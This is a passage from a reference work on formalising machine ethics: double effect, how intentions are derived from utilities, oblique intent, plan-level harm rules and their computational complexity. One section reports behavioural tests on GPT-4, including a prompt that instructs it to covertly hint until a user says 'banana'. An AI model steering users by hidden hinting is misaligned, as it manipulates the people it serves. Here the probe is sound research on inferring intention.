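- **F3a:** the agent intends at least one good effect,
- **F3b:** the agent intends no bad effect, and
- **F4:** no bad effect is a means to a good one.

The conditions correspond closely to those of Lindner and colleagues, except that F1 uses a prohibition where the causal agency model uses a negative utility. The larger difference is in the means test. Lindner and colleagues set the harm to false and leave the victim in place. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove everything the harm involves, including the victim. They delete every background formula that mentions the people or objects in the bad effect, then check whether the good effect still follows. (As printed, the definition subtracts the wrong set and keeps only the formulas that mention them, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

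In the switch version of the trolley simulation, the two people would still be saved if the third person, who is on the other track, were removed, so F4 holds. In the footbridge version, removing the third person would leave no body to stop the trolley, so F4 fails. The two versions differ only on F4, which is why the program forbade only the push.

Removing the person avoids the problem of closeness in the footbridge case, because the man's body disappears with him and nobody can claim to need only the body. In the loop case, removing the man leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so this test forbids throwing the switch there too (this application is the reference's own).

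The test works badly when the good and bad effects involve the same things. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of hitting a window with a bat. If we remove both the bat and the window, the window doesn't break, but we learn little from this about means and ends. They call the definition "far from perfect" and offer it as a first attempt.

In a more serious example, constructed for this report, a drug cures a patient and makes her nauseous. If we remove the patient, nobody is cured, so her nausea counts as a means to her cure and F4 forbids the treatment. Lindner and colleagues' test gives the right answer, because she is still cured when the nausea is set to false. Removing the person therefore works best when the victim and the beneficiary are different people.

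Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state a further condition, C5, which they do not formalise. Under C5, an action with bad effects must be unavoidable, and the agent must prefer a situation in which it was not necessary. This condition would forbid the bystander to throw the switch when the emergency brake is available. It requires reasoning about what the agent would want if things were different, which is hard to compute. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) addresses this kind of reasoning, on the ground that a full formalisation of double effect requires counterfactual statements.

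## Where the intentions in a model come from

Two of the five conditions of double effect depend on what the agent intends, and in a causal agency model the modeller lists those intentions. Suppose a nurse can give a dying patient morphine (a1) or refrain (this reference's own example). The morphine relieves his pain (r := a1) and shortens his life by a day (d := a1), with utilities of +5 and −2. Every row of the table has the same equations, utilities and outcomes.

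| Intentions listed for a1 | Verdict on giving morphine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {a1, r} | Permissible | All five conditions hold, with a total of 3 |
| {a1, r, d} | Forbidden | The nurse intends something bad |
| {a1} | Forbidden | The nurse intends nothing good |

All three lists satisfy the constraints that Lindner and colleagues place on intention sets, so their software can't identify the right one. Instead of writing a list, a modeller can work out what the agent intends from what it believes and wants.

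### Three steps from preferences to intentions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent by an *epistemic state*, which consists of a probability distribution over the situations the agent might be in and a utility for each possible world. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility (EU) and define intention in three steps.

1. **The action.** An agent who does a intended to do it if there was at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility.
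2. **The variables.** The agent intends to affect a variable by doing a if the variable belongs to a minimal set O for which

   EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with the variables in O fixed at the values they would have under a),

   where a′ ranges over a *reference set* of alternatives. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of O satisfies the inequality.
3. **The result.** Among the values that the agent thinks these variables could take after a, the intended one has the highest expected utility.

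The second step contains the main idea. Certain results were the agent's reason for doing a if some alternative would be at least as good as a when those results were guaranteed anyway. The third step covers actions that fail. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. Even if the patient dies, the surgeon intended the cure, because it was the better of the two possible results.

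### Louis, his uncle and his cousin

The first step resolves a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over.

Suppose, using this reference's own numbers, that Louis assigns a utility of 100 to killing his uncle and −50 to running anyone over, and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pedestrian is his uncle. Running the pedestrian over then has an expected utility of 0.1 − 50 = −49.9, while avoiding him has 0, so the action fails the first step.

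In a second example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider a version in which Louis wants both dead and values each death at 50. If he is sure he won't go to jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 in both versions. The table, calculated for this reference, gives the value of not planting it.

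| What is guaranteed anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus dies | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella dies | 0 | 50 |
| Both die | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough to make the bomb pointless, so Louis intends that death but not Sibella's. In the second version, guaranteeing only one of the deaths is not enough. The smallest sufficient set contains both deaths, so he intends both. The definition uses sets because testing one result at a time would imply that he intended neither.

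### Blameworthiness is a different question

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define *degree of blameworthiness* without mentioning intention. To find how blameworthy an action a is for a result φ, compare it with each alternative a′. Let δ be the amount by which a makes φ more probable than a′ does, or 0 if it doesn't. Let c be the cost of an action to the agent, and let N be a number larger than any of these costs. Then

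blameworthiness = the maximum over a′ of δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

The fraction lowers a person's blameworthiness when the alternative had a high cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but with a cost of 9 and N = 10 (this reference's own numbers), his blameworthiness for Tom's death is only 0.1. We can also use probabilities other than the agent's own. For a doctor who didn't read the warnings about a drug, we can use the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

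A bystander who throws the switch in the trolley case has a blameworthiness of 1 for the death of the man on the sidetrack, although he doesn't intend it. By this reference's calculation, a bystander who refrains has a blameworthiness of 1 for the deaths of the five, if throwing the switch is no burden to him. He therefore can't use this measure to decide which action is permissible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that others might call blameworthiness in this sense "responsibility", and that some people would not blame someone for killing one person instead of five.

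An action can also be forbidden when the agent has no blameworthiness, the reverse of a permissible action with full blameworthiness. In an example by Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, δ is 0 and so is Jones's blameworthiness, even though he caused the death and intended it. Double effect still forbids the poisoning because Jones intended the death (this application is the reference's own).

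Psychologists also separate judgments of causation, responsibility and blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises theories by Bernard Weiner and Kelly Shaver in which a person can cause something without being responsible for it, and can be responsible for it without being to blame.

### Choices that remain with the modeller

The derived intentions depend on the reference set. In the earlier example, the man with new shoes saves George instead of Tom and Jim. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If we add the option of saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to keep his shoes intact, since he would rather save the two if his shoes were safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including the choice that society regards as moral. That gives the intuitive answer here, but under double effect we must know the intentions before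 we can determine which choices are moral.

The agent's intentions also depend on which variables the model uses, which raises the problem of closeness again. In the loop version of the trolley case, if the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death too.

The definition gives a stranger result for a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. It implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job and removes her reason to study, so the grades alone form a minimal set. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still have a reason to study. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the example by adding a variable for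 her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she enjoys about the grades from their role as a means to the job.

Even so, deriving intentions can catch mistakes. In the smart-home model, the residents' safety was missing from the list of intentions. By this reference's calculation, lighting the way out is worth 9 to the home, and doing nothing would be worth 10 if the residents were safe anyway. The home therefore intends their safety, which meets the condition that it intend something good, but the evacuation still fails the means condition.

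### Intending only what one can influence

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) keeps the central idea but rejects the third step. Its example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on. This is the best result for the algorithm, but the algorithm can't influence it. Picking the best possible result as the intended one implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep, and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause.

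They build up their own definition in three stages:

- **One result.** An agent intends to cause a result with an action if guaranteeing that some other action also caused it would make that other action just as good.
- **Several results.** Alice donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her donate. As with Louis, we look for a minimal set that would be. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, is not in it.
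- **Particular circumstances.** A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. He intends them to go east only in the circumstances where the minefield is in the east. If a signal is lost and a submarine happens to enter the minefield anyway, he didn't intentionally cause that.

The formal version uses a *structural causal influence model*, which divides variables into decisions, chance events and utilities. The agent follows a policy π, a rule that selects a decision given what the agent observes. It intentionally causes a result in a given setting of the background variables if the result belongs to a set Y for which some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

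E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as under π in the chosen settings].

The chosen settings for the result must include the given one. Both Y and the chosen settings must be minimal, which excludes results that would have occurred regardless. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes a result, its decision is an actual cause of that result in the agent's own model of the world. They also prove that there must be a causal path from the decision through the result to the agent's utility.

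Louis still doesn't intend to kill his uncle with the car, because the model represents the agent's beliefs and Louis believes the uncle and the pedestrian are two people. However, the student's job remains unintended because the definition still requires a minimal set (this reference's own calculation).

### Tests on artificial agents

We can rarely look up an AI system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which we fix a result in the environment and see whether the system changes its policy. If it does, the result was part of what it intended. They prove that this test agrees with the first definition if the system chooses optimally under every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain.

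The test has been applied to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places passes the test, because it stopped running to the end once it had the coin.

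Ward and colleagues then tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, fixing results by adding a sentence to the prompt.

| Situation | Sentence added | Change in GPT-4's answer | Intention inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | From urging an emergency call to recommending aspirin | That the user get medical help |
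| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | The user mentions a banana | It stops hinting | That the user say "banana" |
| The same | The user mentions an apple | It keeps hinting | None concerning "apple" |
| A user wants French instructions for the explosive C-4 translated | The user already knows how to make C-4 | From translating to refusing | That the user learn to make C-4 |

The last inference looks wrong, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or the new sentence may have changed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which case the original intention may have been real. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because a sentence that guarantees a result also gives the model other information.

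These are demonstrations on individual prompts, so they don't show how reliable the test is. The test is also very permissive. A thermostat stops heating when the room is already warm. Because it changes its behaviour when the result is guaranteed, it would count as intending to warm the room (this reference's own example). Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent.

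*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that we can interpret an animal's behaviour because we are fairly sure what it wants. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so the same behaviour fits many intentions.

### An agent who is indifferent to the harm

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, tests Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent on a case from English law. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on the flight will die. The payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths are worth k, which is negative in Ashton's version and 0 if the owner is indifferent to them.

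Planting the bomb is worth 100 + k to him, 100 for the payout and k for the deaths. If the payout were guaranteed, going shopping would be worth 101 and he would do that instead, so he intends the payout. If only the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would be worth k + 1, which is less than 100 + k, so he doesn't intend the deaths. In an extension added for this reference, he enjoys the deaths and k = 5. A guaranteed payout alone would then no longer be enough to make him go shopping, and he would intend both the payout and the deaths.

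Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result for the indifferent bomber. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, foreseeing but not intending that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Double effect still forbids the bombing, but only because the money doesn't outweigh the deaths.

Knobe's research suggests that people ordinarily call some harmful side effects intentional when the derived definitions would not. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which a chief executive starts a profitable programme and says that he doesn't care about the environment. People call the side effect intentional if it harms the environment and unintentional if it helps. The derived definitions give the same answer in both cases because his preferences are the same.

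The law has a separate category for such agents, called *oblique intent*. On Ashton's definition, someone obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds a threshold C, either given the action or given that the action achieves its goal. The second condition covers a bomb that has only a 1.5% chance of exploding but is certain to kill the passengers if it does. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), also by Ashton, points out that the category has a practical advantage because a court need not identify what an algorithm was aiming at.

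This wider notion of intent is incompatible with double effect. The man on the sidetrack is certain to die if the bystander throws the switch, so the bystander obliquely intends his death. If the ban on intended harm covered oblique intent, it would forbid throwing the switch and remove the distinction that double effect is meant to draw (this reference's own observation).

A recent logic of intention supports separating foreseen results from intended ones. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that we may intend one thing without intending another even when we know that each occurs exactly when the other does. For example, a citizen pays her taxes to avoid prosecution, knowing that the monarch always spends them on ceremonies. She intends to pay but not to fund the ceremonies, because how the monarch spends the money is outside her control.

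The definitions based on interventions give the same result. Even if the ceremonies were guaranteed, she would still face prosecution for not paying her taxes, so the ceremonies weren't her reason for paying (this reference's own application).

### When stated and derived intentions differ

Suppose the man on the sidetrack is the bystander's enemy. The bystander says he wants to save the five, so the modeller writes down {a1, ¬c2}, but the man's death is worth 10 to the bystander and the five mean nothing to him. If the death were guaranteed, refraining would also be worth 10, so the derived intention is to kill. Double effect permits throwing the switch under the stated intentions and forbids it under the derived one, although the same people live and die in both cases. This calculation and the next two are this reference's own.

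A lazy bystander raises a different problem. He doesn't care about anyone on the tracks, and the effort of throwing the switch would lower his utility by 1. Refraining is better for him even when nothing is guaranteed, so the minimal set is empty and he would intend nothing by throwing the switch. Double effect requires some good intention, so it forbids him to save the five. A permissibility rule has to apply to every option, but these definitions identify reasons only for options that the agent prefers to the alternatives.

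One remedy is to derive intentions from the moral utilities already in the model, as if the agent wanted what is good. For the trolley case, this gives the same list of intentions as the published model. For the lie to Mr. Smith, it adds his false belief to the list, because if he held that belief anyway, the robot could achieve the same total utility without lying. Harmful means like this one therefore count as intended. But the method gives every agent in the same situation the same intentions, so it can't distinguish a bystander who wants his enemy dead from one who doesn't.

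### How people infer intentions

Observers usually have to infer a person's utilities from what the person does. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models this as Bayesian reasoning. The observer starts with probabilities for what the agent might want, works out what the agent would do in each case, and keeps the cases that fit the observed action. An intention is a minimal set of results whose removal from the decision problem would change the agent's best choice.

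One hundred participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, read stories in which a man called Hank throws the switch. The stories covered 11 arrangements, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. Participants answered yes or no to whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the sidetrack, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated whether Hank valued all lives equally or only loved ones.

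In every arrangement, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save than to kill. They inferred an intention to kill most often when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. Permissibility rose with the number saved and fell with the number killed.

The model predicted permissibility as a weighted average of the probability that Hank intended no harm (weight 0.8) and the net number of lives saved (weight 0.2). Its predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97, or 0.95 in a version with three free parameters instead of five.

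The fit is close, but it is to averages from a single kind of dilemma. All 11 arrangements had a simple sidetrack, so the experiment didn't vary whether a death was a means or a side effect. For that distinction, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop. The experiment supports the claim that people use inferred intentions when they judge permissibility, but it doesn't show whether they are right to do so.

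### Whose intentions count when a machine acts

Intention still has no agreed formal definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that measures intention in systems making sequences of decisions, calls consensus an open problem and cites a standard textbook that described attempts at a definition as "the road to hell".

One dispute is about how much reasoning an intention requires. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper argues that a system trained by reward can meet this definition without planning ahead, but acknowledges that "belief" may be too strong a word for a system with no model of the world.

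Others look for intentions in the people who build the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to design, so that a result is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) goes further and traces responsibility for machine-learning systems to human intentions, graded by what each party knew or should have known.

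On this last view, the intention list in a household robot's model could record what its makers wanted the action to achieve. Investigators could then check the list against design documents and testimony.

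## Judging plans instead of single actions

A household robot that fetches medicine or repairs a heater carries out a sequence of actions. The rules so far judge one action at a time, and applying them to each step of a plan can give the wrong result. Suppose a house is lukewarm because its heater has a faulty valve (this reference's own example). To replace the valve, the robot must first turn the heater off, which leaves the residents cold for a while. If a lukewarm house has a utility of 0, a cold one −2 and a warm one +10, then turning the heater off has a utility of −2 and leaving it on has a utility of 0. The utilitarian principle therefore forbids the first step of the repair, even though the whole repair is the robot's best option.

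Judging steps by their immediate effects also misses harm that comes later. When the bystander in the trolley case pulls the lever, only the lever's position changes at that moment. In their paper on plans, Lindner and colleagues therefore apply the rules to a complete plan and its final state.

### The planning format

The format describes the world with state variables, which can have more than two values. The trolley's position, for example, can be "start", "left track" or "right track".

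- A **fact** is a variable with a particular value, and a **state** gives every variable a value.
- An **action** has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which can depend on the current state. An empty action, which changes nothing, is always available.
- A **timed event** happens by itself at fixed times if its precondition holds.
- A **plan** is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the agent's goal.
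- **Utilities** belong to actions and facts, and can be any real numbers.

In the trolley model, the only action is pulling the lever, and the only event is the trolley's advance at times 1 and 2.

| Time | The bystander pulls the lever | The bystander does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trolley at the start, all six alive | Trolley at the start, all six alive |
| 1 | Trolley on the left track | Trolley on the right track |
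| 2 | The man is dead: total 4 | The five are dead: total −4 |

If a plan is shorter than the list of events, the format adds empty actions until the last event is over. An agent therefore can't avoid a bad verdict by ending the plan before the trolley arrives.

The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of its facts. A plan with final state s_n is permissible under the utilitarian rule if and only if

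u(s_n) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′.

A state must count as "reachable" only if it can be reached after all the timed events. At time 0 all six people are alive, for a total of 6, and if that state counted, the rule would forbid everything the bystander could do (this reference's own observation). Lindner and colleagues compare only the two states in the last row of the table, so they permit pulling the lever and forbid doing nothing.

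The model has finitely many states, so at least one reachable state has the highest total, even if there are infinitely many plans. But that state might not satisfy the agent's goal. If the bystander's goal is to keep the man on the sidetrack alive, only doing nothing achieves it, which the rule forbids, so the bystander has no permissible plan for that goal (again this reference's own application).

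### Harm that is healed before the end

Under the rule, only the final state matters, so harm that is over by then doesn't count. In an example written for this reference, a robot has to bring someone medicine, and a resident is standing in the corridor. The robot can go around through the garden, or it can push past the resident, breaking his arm, and set the arm afterwards. Delivering the medicine has a utility of +5, and a broken arm has a utility of −10.

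| Plan | Final state | Total | Total with a permanent harm fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around | Medicine delivered, arm healthy | 5 | 5 |
| Push past, then set the arm | Medicine delivered, arm healthy | 5 | −5 |
| Push past and leave him | Medicine delivered, arm broken | −5 | −15 |

Both plans that end with a healthy arm have a total utility of 5, so the utilitarian rule permits the robot to break the resident's arm for no reason.

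Lindner and colleagues suggest adding facts that become true when harm happens and then stay true forever. In the last column, "his arm has been broken" is such a fact, with a utility of −10, and the rule permits only walking around. The modeller should also keep the −10 for an arm that is still broken. Otherwise setting the arm would make no difference to the total, and the robot would have no reason to do it.

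A permanent fact counts once, so a modeller who cares how long the pain lasts needs more than one such fact. Permanent facts also make rules against causing harm much stricter. If the pain of an injection is recorded as a permanent bad fact, these rules forbid every vaccination.

### Doing no harm by skipping steps

The do-no-harm principle for single actions asks whether a harm would have occurred without the action. For a plan, the test has to consider leaving out several actions at once:

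1. Carry out the plan and list the bad facts in its final state.
2. Replace any subset of its actions with empty actions and run the shortened plan. If a remaining action's precondition no longer holds, skip that action too.
3. If a bad fact from the list is missing from the final state of any shortened plan, the original plan is forbidden.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) expresses the rule as a formula. A plan satisfies it only if the plan caused none of the bad facts in its final state.

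Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would not be enough. Suppose a patient has a dislocated shoulder, and a robot puts it back and then dislocates it again (this report's version of an abstract case in Lindner and colleagues). The shoulder would also be dislocated if the robot had done nothing, so that comparison would not reveal the harm. But if the robot skipped only the second action, the patient would be well, so the rule forbids the plan.

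Testing subsets also detects overdetermination within a plan. If a robot gives someone two doses of poison, each lethal on its own, the victim survives only if the robot skips both. The rule still fails for the three people who each press a button, because the other two presses are events in each person's model, and a person can skip only their own actions. Both applications of the rule are this report's own.

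By this test, an agent can also be to blame for harm it merely failed to prevent. *Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018), a master's project at the University of Freiburg, gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates around a grid. A train is heading for a crate on a railway track. The player moves right twice and pushes a different crate up onto its goal square, and the train hits the crate on the track. Without one of the two moves, the player would be one square further left, and the same push would move the crate off the track. Because this shortened plan would have prevented the crash, the rule forbids the original one.

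Benninger treats this verdict as correct. But the train would also have crashed if the player had done nothing, and the rule permits doing nothing. The rule therefore forbids an otherwise innocent plan because a shortened version of it would have prevented the crash by accident (this reference's own objection).

The verdict also depends on how the modeller describes the moves. If each move is described as "move from this square to that one" instead of "move right", skipping one makes the later ones impossible. The train then crashes under every shortened plan, so the rule permits the original plan.

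### Asimov's first law

The do-no-harm rule always permits the empty plan, because that plan has no actions to skip. The stricter Asimovian rule, based on Asimov's first law, permits a plan if and only if no alternative plan would have avoided any of the bad facts in its final state, so it can forbid the empty plan.

Every plan that passes this test also passes the do-no-harm test, because a plan with some actions skipped is one of the alternatives. If no alternative avoids the harm, no shortened plan does either.

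The rule applies to each harm separately, regardless of its size. Suppose a robot can reach a drowning child only by trampling a flower bed (this reference's own example). The rule forbids both rescuing the child and sparing the flowers, because each plan leads to a harm that the other would avoid. It likewise forbids both pulling the lever and doing nothing in the trolley case. The rule is useful only when a single plan avoids every harm that could be avoided individually.

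### When a harm is a means within a plan

The do-no-instrumental-harm rule forbids harm only as a means to the agent's goal. In a plan, several actions can produce the same harm, so Lindner and colleagues remove the harmful effect from any subset of the actions instead of setting the harm to false. If removing it from some subset makes the goal fail, the harm was a means.

They explain the need for subsets with two lighting examples, which concern means in general and not harm. In the first, an agent turns on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Removing the light from only one of them leaves the object visible, so we have to remove it from both. In the second, an agent presses a switch twice, and each press toggles a lamp. Removing both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, so we have to remove just one to see that pressing the switch matters.

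A plan that causes no harm can still fail this weaker-sounding rule, as Lindner and colleagues show with an abstract example. An action makes two facts true, p and h, where h is harmful. An event then makes the goal true if p and h have the same value, and makes h true in either case.

| | p and h before the event | Goal reached? | Harm at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | Both true | Yes | Yes |
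| The agent does nothing | Both false | Yes | Yes |
| The agent acts, without the effect h | p true, h false | No | Yes |

The plan passes the do-no-harm test because the harm occurs whether or not the agent acts. But it fails the test that forbids using harm as a means, because the action would not have led to the goal without the harmful effect.

This example seems contrived, because the agent could have reached the goal by doing nothing. A more natural example is this reference's own variation on the footbridge model, in which the bridge will collapse just after the trolley has passed, killing the big man if he is still on it. If the agent pushes him now, his body stops the trolley and the five workers live. The push makes no one worse off, since the man would have died anyway, so the do-no-harm rule permits it. The do-no-instrumental-harm rule still forbids it, because the plan uses his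 death as a means of saving the workers.

The plan version of double effect includes the do-no-instrumental-harm rule as one of its five conditions and treats the goal as the agent's intention. Its condition that the good outweigh the bad requires the whole final state to have a positive total utility, whereas the version for single actions counts only what the action causes. Suppose that while the trolley is moving, someone dies of an illness in a distant hospital, with a utility of −5. If the model includes this death, the final state after pulling the lever totals 4 − 5 = −1 (this reference's own calculation), so double effect forbids the bystander to save the five because of a death unrelated to the trolley.

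### How hard the rules are to check

A robot has limited time to decide whether a plan is permissible. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³ (Stenseke 2023, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*).

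Two harder classes matter here. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Co-NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "no" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that problems complete for either class can't be solved in polynomial time.

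Lindner and colleagues prove the following results for checking a plan that someone has already found.

| Rule | Complexity | What the check has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | Polynomial time | Each action in the plan |
| Do no harm | Co-NP-complete | Subsets of the plan's actions |
| Do no instrumental harm | Co-NP-complete | Subsets of the plan's effects |
| Double effect | Co-NP-complete | Subsets of the plan's effects |
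| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | Every reachable state |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Every alternative plan, for each harm |

One half of the proof for the utilitarian rule shows that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide whether a plan is permitted. To show that a plan is forbidden, we need to show that a better state can be reached. The path to that state may be extremely long, since a model with 30 true-or-false variables has 2^30 states, more than a billion. But a standard method checks whether a path exists by trying every possible halfway state, then doing the same for each half, and so on. It stores only one state at each level, so it needs little memory even though it may run for a very long time.

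The other half of the proof shows that the check is at least as hard as planning, which is PSPACE-complete. It takes any planning problem and adds two new facts, g1 and g2, each with a utility of 1, while everything else has a utility of 0. One new action makes g1 true at any time, and another makes g2 true, but only in a state that satisfies the original goal. The plan that consists only of the action for g1 has a total utility of 1. A total of 2 is reachable if and only if the original problem has a solution, so the utilitarian rule forbids this plan exactly when a solution exists. A program that could quickly check plans under the utilitarian rule could therefore quickly determine whether any given planning problem has a solution.

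The proof for the Asimovian rule is similar. If failing to reach the original goal is the only bad fact, doing nothing is forbidden exactly when the agent could have reached the goal by acting.

We can prove that the do-no-harm rule forbids a plan by naming a bad fact and the actions to skip that would prevent it. Running the shortened plan once is enough to check the proof. To show that the rule is as hard as any problem in co-NP, Lindner and colleagues start from the problem of whether a logical formula can be true. They build a plan with one action for each variable in the formula, where keeping an action means "true" and skipping it means "false". Skipping some set of actions prevents the harm if and only if the formula can be true.

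The utilitarian rule is the simplest to state but among the hardest to check, because it requires comparing a plan with everything the agent could have done instead. The do-no-harm rule requires comparing the plan only with shorter versions of itself. These difficulty results are for the worst case, and a program can check small models such as the trolley case immediately.

### An apparent conflict with earlier results

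Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, say these results conflict with those of Reynolds (2005) in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*. They report that Reynolds found that both consequentialism and deontology need exponential time in the worst case.

The results for the utilitarian rule are compatible, because every problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time. The rule can therefore be PSPACE-complete and still take exponential time in the worst case. The results for deontology are further apart, but Lindner and colleagues assume that the modeller has already labelled each action as good, neutral or bad, so the program only has to read the labels. An agent that must work out for itself whether an action breaks a moral rule has a different and possibly much harder problem.

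Finding the best plan is hard even for an agent that already knows how every plan would turn out. Stenseke imagines an oracle that can tell the agent the outcome of any plan in one step. If the agent can perform each of n actions at most once and their order doesn't matter, it has to ask about 2^n − 1 plans. If the order matters, the number grows factorially. With four actions, there are 15 plans if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does. With ten, there are 1,023 and 9,864,100, by this reference's calculation.

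An agent can save time by remembering earlier verdicts. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated agents that repeatedly faced the same ten situations. One agent tried every action and compared the results each time, while another did this once per situation and then stored the best action as a fixed rule. Both converged on the best results, but the second needed a twentieth of the computing steps. Storing rules suits only situations that recur. Both agents also had to try each action before they knew what it would do, which is unacceptable if one of the actions could kill someone.

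### Searching for harmless plans

A robot also has to find a permissible plan in the first place. Benninger modified Fast Downward, a widely used planning program, to search for plans that satisfy the do-no-harm rule. The program extends unfinished plans step by step, starting with whichever has the lowest score:

score = cost so far + estimated remaining cost + ω × avoidable harms

The weight ω determines how strongly the search avoids harm. The program can't discard an unfinished plan that has caused harm, because a later action might undo the harm. Benninger suggests changing the rule to forbid temporary avoidable harm. The program could then discard such plans at once, which would probably make the search much faster.

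The test puzzles were four versions of Sokoban in which the player could also run over a cat or cause a train crash. The times in the table are for searches without an estimate of the remaining cost. The third column gives times for the search that tested only finished plans for harm, and the last gives times for one that also tested unfinished plans.

| Puzzle | Cheapest plan → harmless plan (cost) | Finished plans only | Unfinished plans too |
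|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 → 10 | 0.002 s | 0.009 s |
| 2 | 7 → 9 | 0.035 s | 3.5 s |
| 3 | 5 → 22 | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| 4 | 5 → 22 | 851 s | Over 3,600 s |

Ordinary search, which ignores harm, took 0.001 seconds on each puzzle and returned plans that crashed the train or killed the cat.

Puzzles 3 and 4 are the same except that puzzle 4 has an unpreventable train crash at the first time step. In puzzle 3, the harmless plan ends without any bad fact, so it passes the test immediately. In puzzle 4, the crash is part of every final state, so to establish that the robot is not responsible for it, the program has to confirm that no shortened version of the plan would have prevented it. This is slow because a plan with 22 actions has 2^22, or 4,194,304, subsets of actions. The program rejects harmful plans much faster because it tests the empty plan first and usually finds that doing nothing would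 have avoided the harm.

A variant that needed less computation guided the search by counting all bad facts, whether or not the player had caused them, and applied the full test only to finished plans. It solved puzzle 4 in 744 seconds. These four small puzzles show how quickly computing time can grow, but not how a robot would perform in a real house. Benninger ran the puzzles with the "from this square to that one" actions, despite the problem with skipped moves. Describing the moves as directions raised the time for translating the small railway example from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

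### Planners from 2025

*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco 2025) uses a language model to turn a general principle, such as privacy or beneficence, into specific rules for a planning problem. A user corrects the rules and rates the importance of their ethical features from 1 to 5. The language model then writes code for the rules, and the system converts this code into action costs. The planner Fast Downward produces one plan with these costs and one without, and the user can compare the two side by side.

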